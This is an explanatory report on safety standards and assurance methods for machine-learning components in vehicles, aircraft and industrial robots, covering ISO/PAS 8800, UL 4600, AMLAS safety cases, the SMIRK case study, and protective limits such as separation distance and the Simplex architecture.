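| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in any industry | Technical specification | In draft |
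| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification | Published December 2024, due for revision |
| UL 4600 | Whole autonomous products, mainly vehicles | Standard | First published 2020 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Road vehicles with an automated driving system | Technical specification | Published 2025 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Aircraft and air traffic systems | Joint aviation guidelines | In draft |

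### Sorting uses of AI

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by technology class (I to III, described in the previous section) and by usage level, which depends on the AI's role. This table applies the usage levels to the power press from the first section, with invented examples.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A camera model stops the press when it detects a hand |
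| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions | A model checks the brake for wear and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | A tool writes the code that stops the press |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not decide automatically | A tool helps design a display of the brake's condition |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model controls the sheet feed, and jams make workers open the guard more often |
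| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer predicts next month's orders |

Existing standards are enough for class I at every level, and for every class at level D. At the other levels, class II needs existing methods of risk reduction plus extra ones chosen for the application. TR 5469 has no solution for class III at those levels.

The class depends on how well engineers can justify the technology. A simple formula is class I if they set its constants from their own knowledge of the brake, because they can then review it like any other design. A deep neural network is more likely to be class II or III, although the software library that does its arithmetic can be class I.

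Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose a reactor's shutdown system fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. A learned controller that raises output but lets the pressure get too high once a year would increase the accident rate to about once in 100 years, even though the shutdown system is unchanged.

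Engineers may also disagree about the level. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that shows operators how leaking hydrogen is likely to spread, alongside an independent conventional shutdown system. The model's designers chose level D. But if operators use the display to isolate leaks earlier, or trust a wrong prediction and wait, the model changes how often the shutdown system has to act. TR 5469 gives that kind of effect as its example of level C.

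For class II, developers work through three stages: collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage they decide which properties they need, choose methods to achieve them and set acceptance criteria. For the press camera, they might require the data to cover every glove colour under every kind of lighting, with at least 500 pictures of each combination. The figure of 500 is invented, and TR 5469 leaves such numbers to the developer. Developers then have to argue that the criteria together meet the overall standard of acceptable risk, such as ALARP or positive risk balance.

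### Turning the report into requirements

ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440 to turn this guidance into requirements. Part 1 contains requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools used to design or check safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the drafting group brings together ISO and IEC's AI committee and IEC's functional safety committee. Part 1 is for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN, the German standards body, so it will not replace IEC 61508.

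TS 22440 was a single document in 2024, before the committees split it into three. Voting and comments on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS. The text of a committee draft can still change considerably in response to comments from national standards bodies. In October 2026 the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in a mailing-list post before a meeting of the drafting group, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025). He was wary of people who put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He wanted AI developers to adopt the habits of functional safety, such as managing requirements, controlling versions and proving that the concept is valid.

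### From a safety requirement to an argument

Carmakers already have more specific guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), to AI. ISO considered detailed requirements impossible because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The document therefore describes how developers can build a safety argument for their own vehicle.

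The argument starts with a requirement from the vehicle's hazard analysis, which developers carry out under the older standards. For the delivery van in the previous section, the requirement might be to stop before hitting anyone in its path. Developers refine it until they can test the learned component against it. At 50 kilometres an hour, the van needs about 21 metres to stop. Suppose its camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector has to work from 30 metres away. The van covers the 9 metres between those two distances in about 0.65 seconds, which allows about six pictures, so the detector must find the person in at least one of them. The refined requirement still doesn't define what counts as a person, but developers can use it to identify which errors matter.

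The developers then analyse how faults in a dataset could lead to dangerous errors, write requirements for the data, and collect, check and maintain it. For the van, they might discover that annotators often overlook people more than 20 metres away, who are only a few pixels tall. A detector trained on those labels could learn to ignore distant people too. A second annotator could check every distant figure, and the developers would also have to check that the pictures resemble the streets where the van will drive.

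They also choose an architecture, which might include a second sensor. They test the learned component alone and then within the complete system, using both simulation and physical tests, and analyse what the remaining errors could cause. They must also justify their confidence in the training software, because a bug there could make the model faulty without introducing a mistake into the van's own code.

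Once the vans are in use, the manufacturer collects data from the road and evaluates any new risks. If it retrains the model, it has to validate and approve the new version before release. It also reviews the safety argument periodically, because a claim about pedestrians may no longer hold once electric scooters become common.

The method also suits simpler components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it, together with ISO 26262, to a model that estimates the charge left in a car battery. The people developing the model must consult repeatedly with those responsible for the wider safety concept. If the estimate were unreliable in the cold, for example, engineers might make the car warn the driver earlier instead of trying to perfect the model.

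### The whole automated vehicle

A good argument for the detector does not cover a badly cleaned camera, a mistake by a remote operator or a missed software update. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 cover the whole automated vehicle, but in different ways (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*).

UL 4600 starts from a safety case, in which developers have to support claims about the vehicle, the infrastructure it depends on and the processes around it, including their software tools and the company's safety culture. It does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. ISO/TS 5083 follows the engineering work more closely, from design through verification and validation to monitoring after deployment. It covers risk criteria, validation measures and cybersecurity, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

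Mudunuri and colleagues combine UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, in line with ISO 26262 and SOTIF, because they consider those older standards insufficient for self-driving vehicles. Suppose the developers claim in their safety case that the van will reach a minimal risk condition if its camera fails. Under UL 4600, they would have to defend that claim and consider what could undermine it, such as poor maintenance. Under ISO/TS 5083, they would design the response, test it at several levels and monitor it in service. Using both standards makes developers less likely to overlook something, but it doesn't strengthen weak test results.

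### Aviation starts with lower-risk uses

The aviation industry is being more restrictive. A joint committee on AI, formed in 2019 by the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a document that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Aviation engineers grade functions by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The first issue goes no higher than level C, according to the committee's presentation to the FAA on a draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Developers therefore can't use it for functions that the hazard assessment puts at A or B.

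ISO/PAS 8800 sets no such limit on how critical a function can be. A carmaker can apply it to a pedestrian detector whose failure could kill someone, whereas the aviation committee has not agreed on guidance for its two most critical levels. The industries grade risk differently, so the comparison is rough, but carmakers should not take the lack of a limit as evidence that the problem of assuring the most critical functions has been solved.

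The aviation document covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a W-shaped process made of two linked Vs. In the first V, engineers write requirements for the model and its data processing, and set quality criteria for the data. They collect and prepare the data, divide it into training, validation and test sets, and train and verify the model. In the second V, they install the frozen model on the aircraft's hardware and test it there.

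Installing a trained model on an aircraft can change it. An aircraft computer is usually less powerful than the computers used for training, so engineers may store the weights less precisely, for example by rounding 0.0317 to 0.03. Each change is tiny, but a network can have millions of weights, so engineers have to show that the installed model performs as well as the trained one.

The committee's first ballot, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a meeting planned for 7 December.

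The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. This is reasonable, since even a well-run process can produce a poor model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the model itself, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure and how much a small change in the input alters the output. When NASA qualifies printed metal, it checks both the process and the product, by locking the process and testing bars from each build.

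The FAA has agreed on a way to approve one neural network. Collins Aerospace developed the network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of a slower calculation. The company had to describe the network, its operating limits and its training data, and provide test results. The case is a useful start, but it gives little guidance for systems that have to act by themselves, because the function is at level D and a pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

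### No common measure of error

These documents discuss how to measure errors and set limits, but none gives a generally accepted limit on how often a learned component may be wrong. A limit is easy to calculate for an invented case, such as the van in the previous section, whose path ten people crossed every hour. To stay within the upper limit for SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the van's detector could miss at most one person in a million. If 100 people crossed every hour, it could miss at most one in 10 million.

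A standard could define how to measure and report errors without setting a single limit for every product. A single limit would be a mistake, because a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable for a backup sensor but far too high for the only one. Design allowables work this way. Different brackets need different strengths, but an A-basis value means the same thing for all of them. Without such a convention, two suppliers could quote the same miss rate after testing on different streets, with different confidence levels and different definitions of a miss.

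In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data, and the MLEAP research project is studying how developers could demonstrate these limits. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed ISO/IEC documents on verifying AI and benchmarking its quality as still under development.

### Models that keep learning or do everything

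The new documents mostly exclude models that keep learning while they perform a safety function. This keeps the test results valid, but a robot can't adapt its safety function to a worn gripper or a new warehouse layout until its developers release another version.

In the van, developers can write separate requirements for the part that detects people. A large end-to-end driving model goes straight from sensor data to steering and braking, so it may have no separate detector to test. Developers can still test how the vehicle behaves, but they lose much of their ability to break vehicle requirements down into component requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning but, according to ISO, not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

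General-purpose models also make it harder to control the data. A van developer can specify and check its own pictures, but a company that builds on another firm's language or vision model may not know what that firm used for training. The company can't carry out the full data process, though it can test the result. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests tests that could contribute evidence, such as how often a system takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation before risky ones, and whether people can interrupt it. The framework is not a functional safety standard.

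The latest draft of EASA's concept paper, released in June 2026, extends its guidance to more advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, so the first issue of ED-324 will not cover this method.

### What the labels mean

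Most of these documents have less authority than a full international standard. According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, a technical report only provides information. A technical specification or a publicly available specification can contain requirements, but it needs less agreement than a full standard, and ISO must replace or withdraw a publicly available specification within six years. Even a full standard is normally voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. For vehicles, a UN working group was still reorganising its reference document on AI in July 2026.

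A specification can gain authority when another document depends on it, as the draft general requirements of IEC 61508 depend on TS 22440 for class II technology.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no common pass mark, so a buyer should be cautious when a supplier advertises that its detector follows it. The supplier may have done careful work, but the buyer still has to examine the argument and the test results.

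Published guidance can also affect how people judge a developer after an accident. Kindermann thought anyone who used AI in a safety function in 2025 would have to explain why they had taken the risk, but he could imagine someday having to explain why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident.

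## How is a safety case for a learned component built, and how far can it be trusted?

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 call for an argument that the system is safe, but leave developers to construct it. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for constructing this argument for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for collecting evidence while a team develops a model, and provides templates for the safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a stop-sign detector as a worked example, and cites the method's use on a wildfire alert system and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis.

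The templates, called argument patterns, are diagrams with blanks to fill in. The main claim is at the top, with narrower claims below it, and each branch ends in a test result or some other document. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

### The six stages

A team works through six stages and returns to an earlier one when something fails.

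| Stage | Claim | Evidence | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's job | The hazard analysis missed a hazard, so no requirement covers it |
| 2. Safety requirements | The numerical requirements for the model capture what the system needs | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets the numbers | An average score hides a dangerous kind of error |
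| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | Data requirements, a log of how the team made the data, and checks on the result | The pictures include too little heavy rain |
| 4. Model training | The team developed the model properly, and it passes the developers' own tests | Development log and internal test results | The developers try so many models that one passes partly by luck |
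| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | Independent test results, and mathematical proofs where possible | The new data have the same gaps as the old |
| 6. Deployment | The model meets the requirements in the real system and continues to do so | Log of assumptions, integration tests and plans for monitoring | The hardware or the surroundings differ from what the team assumed |

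In the stop-sign example, the team starts with how many signs the vehicle could acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps judged against a careful human driver. From that, the number of signs the vehicle will encounter and the number of pictures the camera takes of each, they derive a requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres. The detector must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of pictures.

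At ten pictures a second, that last limit would allow a false stop sign about every ten seconds. The vehicle would be safe only if it had to detect a sign in several pictures before braking. A detector's requirements can therefore be judged only together with the design of the rest of the vehicle, which the team has to describe during scoping.

For the second stage, Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it places them. A single score is convenient but risky, because a detector could miss more signs and still reach 0.90 by making fewer false detections. Paterson and colleagues say that a single threshold is rarely enough, and they expect the team to show that a detector with this score still meets the original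 three requirements.

The score must also hold in varied conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, three of daylight, and three each for how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. That makes 1,728 combinations, so 100 pictures of each would be 172,800 pictures. Some combinations can't occur. The team can fill gaps with synthetic pictures, but it then has to show that synthetic rain affects the detector the same way real rain does.

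Mathematical proof can sometimes support the tests. For instance, a team might prove that fog below a certain density doesn't change the detector's answer for any picture in the verification set. The proof covers only those pictures and that model of fog. Current proof methods also can't handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

Deployment can also reveal hazards that the team missed during scoping. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, already in clinical use, that could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to reopen its hazard analysis, which had not included that error.

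### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can check

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six AMLAS stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. They published the code, 185 gigabytes of data and a complete safety case containing the 34 items AMLAS requires. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

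SMIRK is meant to assist a human driver on country roads. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, open fields, clear daytime weather, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 kilometres an hour.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera picture. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the picture resembles the training data. Ordinary software then applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, and the car brakes as hard as it can.

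The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, although the driver might still brake in time. It could also brake for no reason and cause a fatal crash that the driver would have no chance to prevent. The requirements are therefore much stricter about false detections than about misses. The table compares these requirements with the results on the verification pictures.

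| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With rejection of unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

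Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted the other limits from earlier research. They checked that the 93% was workable for SMIRK but did not calculate it from a tolerable number of injuries, so meeting it is weak evidence that a detector is safe.

All the data came from the simulator. Each of eight human figures moved past a stationary camera car 616 times, at different speeds, angles and distances. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, served as objects to ignore. The team trained the network on three adults and kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for verification, which is a better test than holding back some pictures of the same three adults. Engineers who had not helped to develop the network ran the test. The detector alone missed very few of the new figures, but it made too many false detections. In about half of them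 it mistook a pyramid for a person, and in most of the rest it found the child but marked the position poorly.

The second network was meant to prevent such mistakes. It compresses each picture and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned from the training pictures, it rebuilds similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy marks the picture as unfamiliar. SMIRK then does not brake and leaves the driver to react. With this check, SMIRK rejected every plain shape.

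It also rejected people, which raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the increase. Subtracting the results for the other two human figures from the total leaves about 2,600 misses in roughly 30,000 pictures of the worker within 50metres. That is a miss rate of 8–9%, above the 7% limit, although the average over all the pictures is 3.2%. The second network was trained on two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, so it may have rejected the worker because of the work clothes.

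Worse, once SMIRK has rejected an object in one picture, it ignores that object in all later ones, so wrongly rejecting a person once could stop it from braking for them at all. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group, but SMIRK's miss rate for the child within 50 metres was only 0.81%.

As written, the limit on repeated misses allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-picture runs, but the team tested against 3%. SMIRK's result of 2.3% meets only the looser limit. The mismatch may be a clerical slip, but it means that neither version of SMIRK meets all the requirements as written. The version without the second network makes too many false detections, and the version with it has too many repeated misses. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets the requirements.

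The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 kilometres an hour. Both collisions count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking. Only four of the scenarios involved the construction worker.

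Borg and colleagues are frank about many other limits:

- Almost nothing in the simulated background changes except the clouds, so SMIRK has seen very few things that are not people.
- All the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the plain shapes share another, which may have affected the system tests.
- SMIRK was not designed for people who are sitting or lying on the road, and it misses more of those who are only partly in the picture.
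- The second network is unreliable within 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range.
- Very similar tests can give considerably different results in another simulator.

They also report that the companies were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability. The team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, and accepts that this weakens the work. A safety case for a product on sale could not reasonably leave out that record, since somebody has to answer for each claim.

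### Models that learn by trial and error or take instructions

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Reinforcement learning has no such set, because the model's own actions affect what it encounters next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The developers don't see the verification plan while they work.

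Imrie and colleagues give the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It barely passed the developers' 1,000 trials, with a success rate of 60.2%, and also passed 500 general trials by the verification team. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the planning stage.

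The drop in the success rate could easily be chance, but the increase in unsafe time, from an average of 15.51 steps in the general trials, is much larger. Even the general trials do not show that each mission stayed within the 20-step limit, because an average of 15.51 could include many missions well above 20.

Some newer driving models combine vision and language, so a passenger can give them instructions, including dangerous ones such as reversing while someone is walking behind the car. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes one argument pattern for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second claim is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless.

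Yu and colleagues divide the claims by situation, such as overtaking, changing lanes or reversing, and apply them to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator. They don't report how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction. Their patterns help developers decide what evidence to collect but don't provide that evidence.

### Does a safety case find only what its authors want to find?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice and accept evidence that it is. She says engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting early in the design, when changes are still cheap. SMIRK's results fit her concern, because the team accepted an average and a looser limit that both worked in the system's favour.

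The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors, with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

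The Nimrod loss is strong evidence that a safety case can give false comfort, but weaker evidence against safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have them written by the organisation that operates the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would not start by assuming that the equipment was safe.

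### Recording doubts

Some defenders of safety cases accept the criticism and want the method to include a search for problems. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed the Assurance 2.0 framework to do this. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that existing safety cases have served traditional systems well but work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. The framework calls for developers to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument.

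*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a defeater that suggests a claim is false from one that weakens the reason for believing it. In SMIRK, the detector's miss rate for the construction worker suggests that the claim "the detector finds pedestrians whatever their appearance" is false. The sparse simulated background doesn't show that SMIRK would fail on a real road, but it makes good simulator results weak evidence that it would work there. Developers can address the miss rate by improving the network, but they need a different kind of test to resolve the doubt about the simulator.

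Under Assurance 2.0, the team must resolve each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also recommends writing counter-cases, which argue against the system. This is close to what Leveson asks for. A counter-case would work best if its writers were not the people who wrote the safety case and got credit for the flaws they found.

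*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that counts how many of the doubts about a case, called defeaters, have been resolved, such as 18 out of 20. But the score doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds, and it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, so a reviewer would learn more by reading the two unresolved doubts. A team could also improve its score by listing doubts that are easy to resolve.

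Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, try to make the search more complete. The group, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divides the work into requirements, testing, and the period after deployment, then examines each under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment. The checklist makes it harder to forget a topic, but it can't make anyone examine an unwelcome answer closely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters remain problems for Assurance 2.0.

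Several of the studies that Yu and colleagues list also use language models to find defeaters. This lets researchers produce a long list of doubts with little effort, from a source whose career doesn't depend on the project. Someone still has to decide which doubts matter, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage them.

### Outside challenge and measured claims

QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case shows that a reviewer needs more than formal independence. The reviewer also needs time, access to the evidence and a reason to look for faults. The SMIRK team did better than the Nimrod's advisers by having engineers who had not developed the network verify it, but those engineers belonged to the same research project. Three of the paper's authors decided that some of the final system tests had passed.

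SMIRK's greatest strength is that it is public. Anyone can use the published tables and simple arithmetic to find the miss rate for the construction worker and the changed limit. Most commercial safety cases are confidential, so the public has to rely on regulators or hired assessors for such checks.

Another reply to the critics is to link the claims in a safety case to live measurements, as Lee and colleagues propose, so that the case changes when the system does. For SMIRK, software could recalculate the miss rate for each figure after every retraining and mark the claim as unsupported if the rate for any figure exceeded 7%. If the same software took its limits directly from the requirements, nobody could test against 3% by mistake when the requirement was 1%.

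Measuring how often the system misses pedestrians is much harder on a real road than in a simulator. The simulator software has every pedestrian's position, but a car that misses someone usually has no record that the person was there. Developers can have people label samples of recorded video or compare the camera with another sensor, but both methods can miss people too. Runtime monitors can detect some failures but miss others. It is still better to measure a claim than not to, provided the safety case explains how the measurement could be wrong.

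### Do safety cases reduce harm?

Nobody really knows how far a safety case for a learned component can be trusted. Leveson complained in 2011 that most publications on safety cases gave opinions or explained how to write one, without testing whether safety cases worked. The evidence for AMLAS is still mostly of this kind. Paterson and colleagues cite projects that applied it, and say they are evaluating it further through case studies of whether it is feasible and produces a clear safety case. None of this evidence compares accident rates with and without AMLAS.

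Britain's offshore oil industry, which supporters often cite, is limited evidence that safety cases prevent disasters. It has had none on the scale of Piper Alpha since safety cases became compulsory in 1992, but HSE also took over as the offshore regulator in 1991, and rules introduced after Piper Alpha required emergency valves on pipelines. Such disasters are also rare. If one happened every 20 years on average, there would be an 18% chance of none in the 34 years since 1992.

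Driverless vehicles may eventually provide better evidence, since they have many more accidents to count than oil platforms do. But a company that writes careful safety cases probably also tests more and hires better engineers, so a lower crash rate would not show that the safety cases caused it.

A cheaper experiment would be to plant known flaws in the evidence for a system, such as a type of pedestrian that the detector often misses. Some reviewers would receive a safety case and others the same test reports without the argument, and researchers would count the flaws each group found. This would test whether a written argument helps reviewers find the flaws or distracts them, though it would not measure injuries.

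## What keeps a machine safe when its learned part is wrong?

Engineers can't yet show in a safety case that a learned component errs rarely enough for the most critical jobs, so they also try to make its errors harmless. Some controls limit what the machine can do, regardless of its model's output. Others take over when they detect a problem, which works only if they detect it in time.

### Limits on speed, force and area

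A fence around a robot arm protects people even if the arm's software is completely wrong. So does a motor that is too weak to hurt anyone, or a separate circuit that cuts the power above a set speed. Engineers who use these safeguards don't have to predict how the model will fail.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, limits reduced speed to 250 millimetres per second. The standard's 2025 edition also incorporated ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It includes force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds.

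Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring, a method that *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. In an example with invented figures, the chest has a force limit of 150 newtons and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The chest can absorb 150² ÷ (2 × 25,000), or 0.45 joules, before the force reaches the limit. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 15 kilograms and the person's upper body has one of 30, the combined mass for the collision is 1 ÷ (1/15 + 1/30), or 10 kilograms. The speed limit is √(2 × 0.45 ÷ 10), or 0.3 metres per second.

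In practice, speed limits can be even lower. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the forces and pressures from a robot arm that tightens screws on an engine block. They set its speed to 0.1 metres per second near a worker's chest or hands and 0.05 near the head, compared with 1.6 when nobody was close. An arm that always moved slowly enough to touch people safely would get little done, so many factories let their arms move fast while people are far away.

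### Keeping enough distance to stop

A robot that speeds up when people are far away has to slow down or stop before they can reach it. The minimum distance at which it must react is called the protective separation distance. The formula for this distance used to be in a separate specification, but Hartmann and colleagues note that it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. A margin of 0.3 metres covers both errors in measuring the positions of the person and robot and the distance a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor responds.

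| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach during reaction and stopping | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margin | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 1.71 m |

The second column of results shows the effect of replacing a fast sensor with a slower learned detector. Each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres, because both the person and the robot keep moving. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres per second would bring the distance back down to about 0.98 metres, most of which comes from the person's approach.

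Learned detectors can be much slower than this. Bricher and Müller tested four, and the longest time the robot took to slow down after an event ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds, depending on the detector. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.49 to 1.30 metres in that time. They used an older computer, and newer hardware should be faster. But they measured each detector for only five minutes, so longer delays may occur over a year of use.

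A detector's accuracy matters as well as its speed. The slowest detector, which outlines individual body parts, placed people to within about 15 centimetres, while one that draws a box around the whole body could be wrong by over 70. The slowest detector also gave the shortest working cycle, 22.8 seconds compared with 27.0 for a conventional laser scanner, partly because the scanner needs a generous allowance for people reaching past it. This is promising, but the trial involved one worker and one task, and Bricher and Müller say the system is not certified. They also found poses in which a detector missed the person entirely, and keeping a separation distance can't protect someone the system hasn't detected.

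The required separation between person and robot also depends on how fast engineers assume people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With the paper's other figures, that gives a separation of about 0.33 metres, before adding the robot's braking distance. At 1.6 metres per second, it would be 0.51 metres. Somebody lunging for a falling tool could easily move faster than 0.8 metres per second.

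### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture pairs a learned controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the learned controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks the machine's state. If the state becomes dangerous, the monitor switches control to the simple controller, and it may switch back once the danger has passed.

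*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple backup controller doesn't have to do the same job as the learned one. A delivery robot might need a large neural network to find its way through a crowd, but its backup may only need to brake in a straight line.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Nesti and colleagues demonstrated this with a pendulum that a motor balances upright. If the pole leans a little, the simple controller can bring it back, but beyond a certain combination of angle and speed nothing can stop it falling. Engineers can calculate a set of states from which recovery is certain, and the monitor switches before the pendulum leaves that set. The calculation is conservative and leaves out some states from which the controller could have recovered, so the monitor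 sometimes switches when it doesn't need to.

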